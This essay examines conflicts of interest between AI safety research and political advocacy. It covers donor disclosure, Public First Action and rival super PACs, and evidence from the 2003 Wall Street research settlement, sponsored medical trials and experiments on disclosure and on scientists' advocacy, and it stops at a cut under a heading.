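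Donors can also lobby. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which still uses the grant-maker's former name, filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 spent with the firm Kyle House Group, according to Legis1. The filings don't give the area of interest, so the lobbying may have had nothing to do with AI. If it did, even research groups that stayed out of politics would be taking money from a donor that lobbies on AI. Grant-makers could fix this by telling their grantees which bills they lobby on, so that the grantees could list those bills next to the donor's name.

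### Public First Action

Public First Action, the largest campaign for AI safeguards, is also the one whose donors are hardest to trace. It is a 501(c)(4) that two former members of Congress launched in late 2025. It lobbies officials, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), and it funds three super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of the candidates. One supports Democrats, one supports Republicans, and one works with both.

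Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June the group had raised $80 million, with nothing more from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so Anthropic's share is public only because Anthropic announced it. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Brad Carson, who runs the group, said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given.

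The main criticism is that a group demanding transparency from AI companies should be transparent itself. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that super PACs normally have to name their donors, but can list Public First Action as the source and leave its donors anonymous. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way. By early November the total was $24.3 million, based on figures in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

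None of that money can come directly from Anthropic, which barred Public First Action from using its gifts to influence the election of any candidate. But the gifts could free up other donors' money for that purpose, and they may also raise the amount the group can spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) can't have elections as its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that election spending must be less than half of its total spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit.

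The public didn't know about the restriction for about two months. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed it only after the publication asked whether the first gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. News reports had assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads, and neither side corrected them. Transformer thinks this probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a match for its richer opponent. The July announcement stated the restriction plainly, as the first one should have.

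That opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Most of its $125 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The super PAC names its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to. OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs and that the Brockmans gave as individuals. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company also asks advocacy groups to "be honest about whom they represent". That standard is harder for OpenAI itself to meet when its president is among the biggest donors on one side.

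Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley whose name was public because he had given $500,000 directly to the group's super PACs, defended the arrangement. He said that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". That is true of Washington in general, but a group whose top issue is accountability has set itself a higher standard.

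A better defense of donor anonymity would be that some donors could be harmed for giving. An OpenAI employee who opposes a campaign funded by OpenAI's president has an obvious reason to stay anonymous. But Public First Action could keep that donor's name private and still publish what share of its money came from each company's employees, as Transluce does.

Anthropic's motives are also disputed. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policies it supports would bring companies like itself "more scrutiny" and were not for its own benefit. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics think some of these policies would benefit the company. Both could be right, since a costly rule can still help a company if it costs that company's rivals more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as one problem. It counts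 more than $180 million from AI companies and their backers to super PACs and groups with hidden donors, and calls for stronger disclosure rules for all of them.

The sums are very large next to the research budgets. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate in New York. The $50.7 million is slightly more than the total of Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI since 2022. The campaign ads that Koltai examined presented candidates as for or against President Trump, depending on the audience, and many didn't mention AI. Voters couldn't learn the sponsor's main interest from those ads, let alone the names of the people who paid for them.

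The main problem for research groups is that the campaign and the research rely on some of the same people. Anthropic's employees help to fund Transluce, and Anthropic's alignment lead, Jan Leike, gave to Public First Action's super PACs. When it announced its second gift, Anthropic argued that developers should have to submit their safety findings to independent evaluation. If the campaign succeeds, evaluators such as Transluce will have more work. This is not improper, and the evaluators may well be right that the work is necessary. But a critic could argue that the same company and its staff are paying for the findings, the campaign based on them, and the demand for more findings. The evaluators' current disclosures would not be enough to rebut that argument.

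### The argument for more open advocacy

Firewalls are meant to protect research from advocacy, but Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that people who worry about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. He made clear at the start of his argument that he had a stake in it, because his group had failed to get money from the usual donors and was 30 days from closing.

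Green-Lowe argues that Congress doesn't act on analysis alone. Its members want laws that are popular as well as good, and they want to know who supports a bill before they support it themselves. His example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a fairly uncontroversial bill that would have provided $5 million to develop checks on the customers of companies selling synthetic DNA. His group was the only organization listed as endorsing it. He thought the lack of other endorsements would suggest to Congress that experts didn't consider the danger important.

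A charity could have endorsed that bill within its lobbying allowance, so the law doesn't explain why groups stayed silent. Some may have done so to look neutral. The drawback is that members of Congress presumably can't tell a group that is avoiding politics from one that doesn't care.

The evidence that Green-Lowe's approach worked is mixed. With an average of about six full-time staff, the Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, which he attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress. The lobbying was cheap, costing $531,720 between 2024 and mid-2025, according to Legis1.

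His complaint about funding quickly became outdated. Public First Action raised $80 million in well under a year, so money for advocacy is no longer scarce. But most of it has gone to a group that also spends on elections, while he was asking for patient, open lobbying by people who explain a specific bill to the staff who will write it.

Green-Lowe's group also shows why a firewall is useful. It published 14 research papers, and he said such papers helped persuade congressional staff to take its concerns seriously and agree to meetings. That is a reasonable way to run a campaign, but it gives the group a reason to prefer some findings to others. He also welcomed journalists moving on from what he called an "unhealthy interest" in the movement's funding, though readers would have good reason to consider that funding when deciding how much to trust the papers.

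Even so, he argued that evaluators have little bargaining power because no law requires AI companies to let them in. Research groups can't fix that by improving their own rules. His model bill would have made audits mandatory and allowed a government office to block a model if an audit was inadequate. Someone has to lobby for a law like that, and nobody in the field would do it if every organization adopted Epoch AI's rule.

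## Do walls and screening change what researchers write?

An organization that gives up lobbying, as Epoch AI has, loses some influence over laws. It gains little in exchange if its researchers write what they would have written anyway, though readers may still trust them more. People who recommend separate organizations, screening and outside review expect these measures to change findings, while people who worry about dependence on donors expect them to change mostly appearances. Very little evidence comes from research groups that run their own campaigns. The firewall whose effects have been measured best is the one regulators imposed on stock research at Wall Street banks in 2003.

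### Analysts and bankers

Large banks employ stock analysts, who advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and investment bankers, who earn fees by helping the same companies issue shares or merge. A banker who wants a company's business would like the bank's analyst to praise the company's stock. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, investigators said they had found that analysts' pay depended partly on how much they helped the bankers, that bankers evaluated the analysts' work, and that bankers implicitly promised favorable research to companies whose business they wanted.

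Ten banks settled with regulators in April 2003, at a cost of more than $1.4 billion, and two more settled in 2004. Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement, each bank had to:

- put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments
- stop tying analysts' pay to banking revenue or to bankers' opinions of them
- keep bankers out of decisions about which companies to cover
- keep analysts out of efforts to win banking business
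- restrict contact between the two groups to specified circumstances

The battery institute resembles these banks because its campaign director, like their bankers, has an easier job if colleagues' research comes out a certain way. The settlement's rules on pay and contact go well beyond what tax law requires of a charity and its sister organization.

### The fall in "buy" ratings

Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, studied how banks and brokers distributed their ratings between January 1996 and June 2003. They had 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms, covering more than 12,000 companies. These figures come from the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), which announced the results:

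| | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak, around 2000 | 74% | 2% |
| Middle of 2002 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 17% |

The steep drop in late 2002 coincided with a new rule from the brokers' own regulatory body requiring every research report to print the percentages of the firm's ratings that were buys, holds and sells. Reuven Lehavy, who co-wrote the study, thought the rule had played an important role, but that the weak economy and falling stock market had also contributed. That seems right, because 14 points of the 32-point fall came before the rule took effect.

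This is weaker evidence for walls than it appears. The same rule barred bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, so the figures don't show how much of the effect came from the wall and how much came from making firms publish embarrassing percentages. The sample also ends four months before a court approved the settlement, though the banks had known since late 2002 that it was coming.

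Some of the change was only in the labels. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, found that brokers often rated stocks with poor prospects "hold" before the new rules. After the rules took effect, the ten biggest banks began to rate such stocks "sell", and investors reacted accordingly. Similarly, if the battery institute replaced "dangerous" with "elevated risk" throughout its reports, a count of alarming words would fall without any change in its estimates.

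### Analysts with something to gain

A better test compares analysts whose banks have business with a company to analysts whose banks don't. A falling market should make both groups more pessimistic, so if the gap between them shrinks, the market is a less likely explanation. Madureira made this comparison using ratings from July 1995 to December 2003. Before the rules, the odds of an optimistic new rating were 50% higher if the analyst's bank had helped the company sell shares. After the rules, this difference largely disappeared.

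Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) got a similar result in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, which compared November 2000 to August 2002 with September 2002 to December 2004. In the later period, ties to a company no longer made an analyst more likely to recommend its stock. But analysts with ties were still reluctant to issue negative ratings, and recommendations overall were less informative to investors than before, perhaps partly because many firms had moved from five rating levels to three.

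At the battery institute, a wall might stop analysts from exaggerating the number of fires, but the reluctance to be negative might still make them hesitate to publish a report concluding that indoor batteries are safe. An outsider who checked only the alarming reports would miss that hesitation.

GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Five of the six that looked at the distribution or relative optimism of ratings found that analysts had become less positive, more negative, or both. Results were mixed on whether investors who followed the advice made more money and whether earnings forecasts became more accurate. An analyst free of bankers' influence may be less biased but can still be wrong about a company.

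### The wall or the punishment

The settlement covered only 12 banks, while the brokers' industry rules covered every firm, so researchers can also compare those 12 with the rest. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017) describes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of ratings from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each analyst's rating was from the stock's median rating, then compared analysts with and without business ties to the company.

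At the 12 banks, the bias fell by as much as 81% after the settlement and was gone by the end of the period, but it remained strong at other banks. Kadan and colleagues had found less remaining bias, perhaps partly because most earlier studies looked mainly at share sales, while Larocque's team also counted bond sales and merger advice as business ties.

The 12 banks had the stricter wall, but they had also paid heavy fines and had a record that regulators could use against them if they misbehaved again. Larocque thinks biased research had become much more costly for them. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest*, a European study by Dubois, Fresard and Dumontier, suggests that penalties matter a good deal. It examined 261,260 stock recommendations in 13 countries between 1997 and 2007. European Union countries adopted the same rules on analysts' conflicts of interest at different times and chose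 their own penalties.

Before the rules, 60% of the ratings from brokers with business ties were buys, compared with 46% from other brokers. Afterward, the share fell to 51% for brokers with ties and barely changed for the others. The excess optimism virtually disappeared in countries with severe penalties, but fell by only about 70% in those with milder ones. It also fell further where regulators had more money and staff. Countries differ in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that the same rule works better when the penalties for breaking it are severe.

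Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017), in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, compared US analysts with analysts in countries that the settlement didn't directly affect. Among analysts whose employers were advising on a merger, optimism measured over the 180 days around the announcement fell more in the United States. The evidence for the 90 days before the announcement was mixed.

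AI safety groups face no penalties like these. An evaluator that breaks AEF-1 may lose some reputation, but no regulator will fine it. Judging by the evidence from banks, a voluntary wall between a group's researchers and its lobbyists would probably do less than the settlement did, even if the written rules were identical.

Hiring also mattered. The bias that remained at the 12 banks just after the settlement came from analysts who had worked there before it, while their replacements showed none. Similarly, if the battery institute moved its campaign director to a sister organization, analysts who had spent two years helping the campaign might keep defining fires as they always had.

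A bank's wall also blocks a simpler kind of influence than a campaign's. Bankers affected analysts through pay and performance reviews, and a rule can take those powers away. The battery analysts may want the ban because they believe it will save lives, and moving the campaign director to another building won't change that belief. Larocque's method detects an analyst who is more optimistic than the others, but not a mistake they all share. If every group studying a risk from AI leaned the same way, comparing them with one another would not reveal the bias.

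### Review by colleagues

The settlement also required each of the 12 banks to set up a committee to check rating changes and large changes in price targets, which are analysts' forecasts of a stock's price. Research managers could sit on it, but bankers couldn't. In *Equity Research Departments’ Internal Review Policies and Analysts’ Information Production*, Piorkowski (2024) studied how these committees affected the forecasts.

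UBS said publicly that any change of 10% or more needed the committee's approval. After the settlement, its analysts made fewer changes above 10% and more below it. The pattern of changes suggests Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers had the same threshold. At these three banks, changes large enough to need review came out later, relative to smaller ones, than they had before the settlement. Piorkowski found little evidence that they were less optimistic.

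The National Academies use outside reviewers, so this isn't a fair test of their system. But the dodge would be easy to copy. If the battery institute sent a report for outside review only when its fire estimate had changed by more than 10%, its analysts might keep changes just below 10% to avoid review. Reviewing a random sample of the reports with smaller changes would make this harder.

Analysts also found a new way to single out stocks. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* reports that after the settlement they widely used a "top pick" label for their best ideas, and that the companies picked were more likely to be banking clients. The picks were also better investments than ordinary buy recommendations, so the label can't have been just a favor to clients. Still, restricting one kind of statement gives people a reason to use another. A research group that reviews its reports strictly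 should probably review its press releases and social media posts the same way.

### The end of the settlement

The settlement is no longer in force. On December 5, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, agreed to end the banks' remaining obligations, subject to a court's approval. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) cites Rule 2241, adopted in 2015 by the brokers' regulator FINRA, as one reason. The court has since approved the change, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*.

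Rule 2241 keeps much of the wall and also covers more than 250 other firms. Bankers still can't review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, but a chaperone no longer has to attend every communication between analysts and bankers. Arthur Levitt, a former head of the SEC, criticized the decision in the Wall Street Journal.

Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, replied in defense of its rules that the settlement hadn't prevented misconduct in 2014, when analysts at several of the banks improperly helped seek business from a company planning to sell shares. That shows the separation between analysts and bankers sometimes failed, which isn't an obvious reason to weaken it. His better argument is that the settlement never covered most firms. Larocque's team found the older industry rules largely ineffective at banks outside the settlement, but their data end in 2009, so they can't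 show whether Rule 2241 works better. FINRA plans to streamline its research rules further and held a roundtable on them in January 2026.

### Good trials with favorable results

Medicine has the best measurements of the problem that firewalls are supposed to solve. Lundh and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, a network that pools medical research, and found that company-sponsored studies favored products more often than independent studies did. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For favorable conclusions, the figure would be about 67.

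The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether too many patients dropped out. But those checks don't cover whether the trial was worth running. A company's trial can pass them even if it compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or measures the outcome on which the company's drug is likely to look best. Companies may also be good at picking drugs that work, which would produce some favorable results without any bias.

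Outside reviewers of the fire count would also fail to notice that the boiler fires were missing. Screening the analysts for financial ties wouldn't fix this, even if the screening worked better than it has at the National Academies.

The review is weaker evidence of how much campaigning affects research findings. Lundh and colleagues compared studies by who paid for them, and didn't test whether a campaigning charity reports higher risks than one that stays out of politics. The result that would help a campaign is often as obvious as the one that would help a drug company, but that alone doesn't show that the effect on findings is as large.

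### Nuclear policy and New America

Studies of think tanks rely much more on what people say about their own work. For *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) interviewed nuclear weapons policy analysts and research grant managers. They concluded that funding from organizations with a stake in nuclear policy restricts intellectual freedom because funders or managers sometimes censor work, analysts censor themselves, and people whose views appeal to funders are more likely to get jobs and grants.

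Interviews are useful for learning about self-censorship because published reports don't show what analysts decided to leave out, but they are a poor way to learn how common it is. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, while people who have adapted completely may not notice they are holding back. The study also has no comparison like the one between sanctioned and other banks, so it can't show whether a wall or a conflict-of-interest policy would have helped.

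Self-censorship probably extends fairly easily to campaigns, even when no donor is involved. A junior battery analyst who doubts the fire count has to raise it with colleagues who have been quoting it to senators. Filtering extends to campaigns too, since few people who think indoor batteries are harmless will apply to an institute that wants to ban them.

The best-known dispute of this kind involved New America, a Washington think tank, and its Open Markets team, which studied monopolies and campaigned against them. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google about $2.7 billion for abusing its power in online search. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, posted a statement praising the decision. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had once chaired the think tank's board.

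That August, The New York Times reported that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and that she told Lynn soon afterward that his team had to leave. Lynn believed Google's money was the reason. Slaughter denied it and blamed his repeated failure to be open and cooperative with colleagues. In an email to him quoted by the newspaper, she also denied that the content of his work was the cause, but accused him of putting the whole institution at risk. Google said it respected the independence of the groups it funded.

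Both accounts could be partly true. A manager may find a colleague much harder to tolerate once he or she has upset a major donor, and may honestly remember only the colleague's behavior. To judge the donor's influence, an outsider would need to know how New America treated equally difficult people whose work pleased its donors, which one case can't show.

Open Markets was the campaigning group here, so the case is mainly evidence about donors. But a campaigning institute could just as conveniently cite "collegiality" to dismiss an analyst who published a low count three weeks before a vote. The institute could protect its analysts by promising in writing not to fire anyone over a finding, and by having someone outside the campaign review any dismissal that follows an unwelcome report.

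### METR's judgment calls

METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that its relationships with AI companies had affected some of its judgment calls. Such admissions are rare, and this one is stronger evidence than a critic's account of donors and friendships because it comes from the organization that made the calls. It also suggests that refusing companies' money isn't enough to prevent their influence, because METR still has other ties to them.

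METR's admission doesn't measure the size of the effect, and people aren't very good at noticing what has swayed them. METR may have missed some judgment calls that were affected, or been too hard on itself about others. Evaluators that admit nothing may have been affected just as much, and assuming otherwise would penalize METR for being candid.

Campaign groups could usefully copy the practice. The battery institute might publish its fire count with a page listing the five or six decisions that most affected the total, the count under each alternative, and whether anyone working on the bill had expressed a view on them. If including units that smoked and shut themselves off doubled the count, and the campaign director had argued for including them, a senator could see that from the page.

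### A test for campaign pressure

Outsiders could measure a campaign's effect on research by repeating the researchers' judgments blind. For example, they could read the original records of several hundred battery incidents, with the institute's name and conclusions removed, and decide which ones were fires. The difference between their fire rate and the institute's published rate would show how far the institute's judgments were biased in favor of the bill.

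A gap at one institute might reflect an honest disagreement about what counts as a fire, so the study would also need to follow institutes that move their campaigns elsewhere and similar ones that don't. In this invented example, the figures are fires per 100,000 units by which the published rate exceeds the outsiders' rate:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute that moves its campaign out | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
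| Institute that keeps its campaign | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The estimated effect of the move is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. By this estimate, moving the campaign out reduced exaggeration by 0.3 fires per 100,000 beyond the improvement that happened anyway. With only two institutes, this could easily be luck, and a real study would need many more.

AI safety has few organizations of any one kind, and most won't change their structure for an experiment, so it would be easier to randomize individual projects. For each new report, a group that does both research and lobbying could decide at random whether its policy staff may see the draft and comment before release. Outsiders would then rate the evidence and the wording without knowing which reports the policy staff had seen. For tests of AI models, the outsiders might read records of a model's behavior, with the names of the developer and evaluator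 removed, and decide whether each record showed deception.

This would test the rule about access to drafts, which is only one part of a wall. It wouldn't remove the analysts' own hopes for the law, because they would know about the campaign either way. The outsiders would have to include people who doubt that advanced AI is very dangerous, or they might share the bias they were supposed to detect. Companies would also have to show them confidential records, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that won't be easy to arrange.

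Preregistration would allow an easier check, especially if each group also committed to a publication date. Outsiders would list every departure from the plan that changed the result and note whether the change helped the group's campaign. If departures were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that 18 or more of 20 would help the campaign would be about 1 in 5,000. Real departures are often connected, since one new definition can alter several results, so the true chance would be higher, but a pattern that lopsided would still need explaining.

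Neither check covers which questions the group chooses to research. To test that, the study could ask legislators from both parties, before any research begins, what they would need to know to vote on the bill. At the end, it could compare their answers with what the group published.

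## Do disclosure and separation change how readers judge research?

Even if a firewall changes no findings, it could help people decide what to trust. Supporters of disclosure expect a senator who sees the donor's name on the fire report to rely on it a little less. People who want lobbying moved elsewhere expect the senator to trust the analysts more once they have nothing to do with the bill. Experiments have tested similar ideas by varying what people learn about the source of advice or research. The experiments on disclosure have conflicting results, and the effect of advocacy depends a lot on what the researcher advocates.

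### Advice about coin jars

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied whether disclosure protects people who depend on a biased adviser. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, split into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each, from about three feet away, and earned more for guessing their values accurately. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

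Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high. In that case, the estimator either didn't know about the incentive or read about it in large type under the advice. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, in secret | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
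|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, the advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. The estimators moved further away from the advice, but only by about $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. Disclosure was supposed to protect the estimators, but their errors grew significantly and they probably ended up with less money.

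Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they wrote, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore 2011) tested both explanations further. An analyst at the battery institute who has printed the donor's name on the first page might feel freer to write a bold summary.

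The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them toward the right answer. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though the individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 on average when their incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

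This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But the extra exaggeration outweighed this, and Cain reports effects on earnings similar to those in the first experiment.

A policy institute has a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous student. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, though they thought disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That is some reason to doubt that reputation solves the problem. But readers can check much more in a fire report than in an estimate of the coins in a jar, so the size of the effect in these experiments probably doesn't carry over to such reports.

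### Doctors who read summaries

Doctors, who have more training than the students did, reacted strongly to information about who funded a trial in a well-known experiment that Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published in 2012. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains the design. The researchers gave 269 doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and chest pain. The trials had three levels of rigor. Each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or mentioned no funder.

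The doctors could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. But when two trials were equally rigorous, the doctors found the company-funded one less credible and were less willing to act on it.

The Incidental Economist points out that this could be rational, even though it looks unfair to a company that ran a good trial. A reader can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld data, left other trials with bad results unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company research, readers should trust it less even when the visible methods are good, but it is much harder to work out how much less.

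Other experiments on doctors have not found the same effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) found that naming the funder didn't change how credible Dutch psychiatrists considered a trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

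Part of the disagreement may come from how obvious the experiment's purpose was. Each doctor in Kesselheim's study read three summaries with different funders, so the funding was easy to notice, and doctors know they are supposed to distrust drug companies. Someone who reads one report at a time for work may barely look at the funding note.

### Peer reviewers who read whole papers

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, avoided this problem by running their trial inside a working medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between June 2014 and January 2018, the journal sent 1,480 manuscripts to 838 reviewers. About half of the reviews came from people who had received the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations, on the medical journal editors' standard form, and the rest came from people who had received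 only the manuscript. Most of the analysis compares reviews of the same manuscript by people in the two groups.

The declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who received them gave an average score of 2.74, compared with 2.70 from the others. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 from reviewers who knew about it and 2.85 from those who didn't, so knowing about the conflict, if anything, slightly raised the scores. The trial was easily large enough to detect a difference of about 0.4, which the journal's editors had earlier indicated could change their decision on a paper.

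In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received a declaration remembered it. Reviewers considered conflicts of interest important and strongly believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same one. Most of those asked also said the declaration hadn't affected their written comments.

One weakness is that the study counted a lot of fairly harmless funding as a conflict. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with declared conflicts reported company funding, while 140 reported government funding. Reviewers had little reason to mark down a manuscript for a government grant. Manuscripts with company funding scored 2.88 with the declaration and 2.85 without it, but this group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

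The reviewers may also have felt no need for the declaration because they could read the methods. John and colleagues doubt this, arguing that if reviewers could spot bias in the text, papers with conflicts should have scored lower even when reviewers weren't told about them, but these papers scored slightly higher. This isn't conclusive, since authors with funding may do better work. Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored trials do well on standard tests of method, so a reviewer who looks only at the methods may find nothing to criticize.

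In 2017 the National Academies decided that the drafts reviewers read should name any authors with conflicts of interest. The trial suggests that telling reviewers about a conflict may not be enough, although the Academies' reviewers do a different job from a journal's. John and colleagues note that the journal's reviewers weren't told what to do with the information. They could have recommended rejection, checked the methods more closely or asked for another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. The researchers suggest that editors could send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or a specialist in methods. The battery institute could do the same whenever a donor has a stake in a report.

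### How far to discount

The three experiments gave readers different tasks. The estimators had seen the jar only briefly, so they relied on the advice even after the warning. The doctors had a short summary, and the funder's name was one of their few clues to what the authors might have left out. The peer reviewers had the whole paper and the skill to judge it, and the declaration added little they knew how to use. A legislator reading a fire report is probably most like the doctors, with some experience and very little time.

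None of these readers knew how large the correction should be. Even knowing the direction of a bias may not help much. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, and others learned that it was random. The students' answers shifted toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

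A calculation with invented probabilities shows what the senator would need to know. Suppose the senator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that indoor batteries are especially dangerous.

| Institute | Chance it reports danger if the danger is real | Chance it reports danger if there is none | How sure the senator should be after a report of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% |
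| Leans toward the bill | 90% | 45% | 67% |
| Always reports danger | 100% | 100% | 50% |

For the institute that leans toward the bill, the calculation is:

0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.67

How much the senator should discount the report depends on how often the institute would report a danger that isn't there. The senator can learn from a donor's name which way the institute might lean, but not whether it belongs in the second row or the third. Ignoring the donor would make the senator too confident in the report, but rejecting every report with an interested donor would throw away good evidence.

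In medicine, comparisons of sponsored and independent studies give readers a rough idea of the size of the bias. For AI evaluations, as for battery fires, readers have much less evidence of this kind. When METR discloses that an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, readers learn something they should know, but they can't tell how much to correct for it. A list of the judgment calls behind the result would help them more.

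Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, offer another reason for the mixed results. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. People know to discount what a liar says, but it is much harder to correct for an analyst who honestly believes in the ban and defines fires a little too broadly.

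Disclosure may be worthwhile even if readers make poor use of it. John and colleagues note that it lets watchdog groups study the link between money and findings, and that researchers who know they will have to declare a payment may turn it down or write more cautiously. Moral licensing works the other way, since a researcher who has already taken the money may feel that declaring it is enough. Both effects could be real, and Transparify's ratings, which rewarded openness, couldn't show which was stronger.

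### A climate scientist on Facebook

Disclosure is supposed to make readers suspicious when they have reason to be. Groups that give up lobbying worry that it would lose them trust they deserve. Experiments on scientists who speak out suggest that people are fairly tolerant of it, so lobbying may do less damage to trust than these groups fear.

John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in the summer of 2014. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. The post had six versions with different degrees of advocacy, such as discussing policy options, urging people to act, or recommending a particular policy.

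Only one of the six statements damaged Wilson's credibility. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that people trusted him less when he called for new nuclear power plants, but not when he made another specific recommendation. This suggests that people object more to particular positions than to a scientist taking a position at all.

Before the study, Kotcher spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, where he saw scientists worry about advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. His team hoped that scientists would rely less on intuition and anecdote when deciding how far to take their advocacy. In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light"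 to say anything they liked, according to the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

The experiment is more reassuring for an AI researcher who writes one opinion piece in favor of audits than for an institute that spends two years lobbying for a bill. The participants read a single post by a stranger, and most presumably had no vote on his advice. A senator who has met the institute's campaign director six times may react differently. A proposal to restrict AI development might also be closer to the nuclear case if many readers strongly oppose it.

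### *Nature* and the 2020 election

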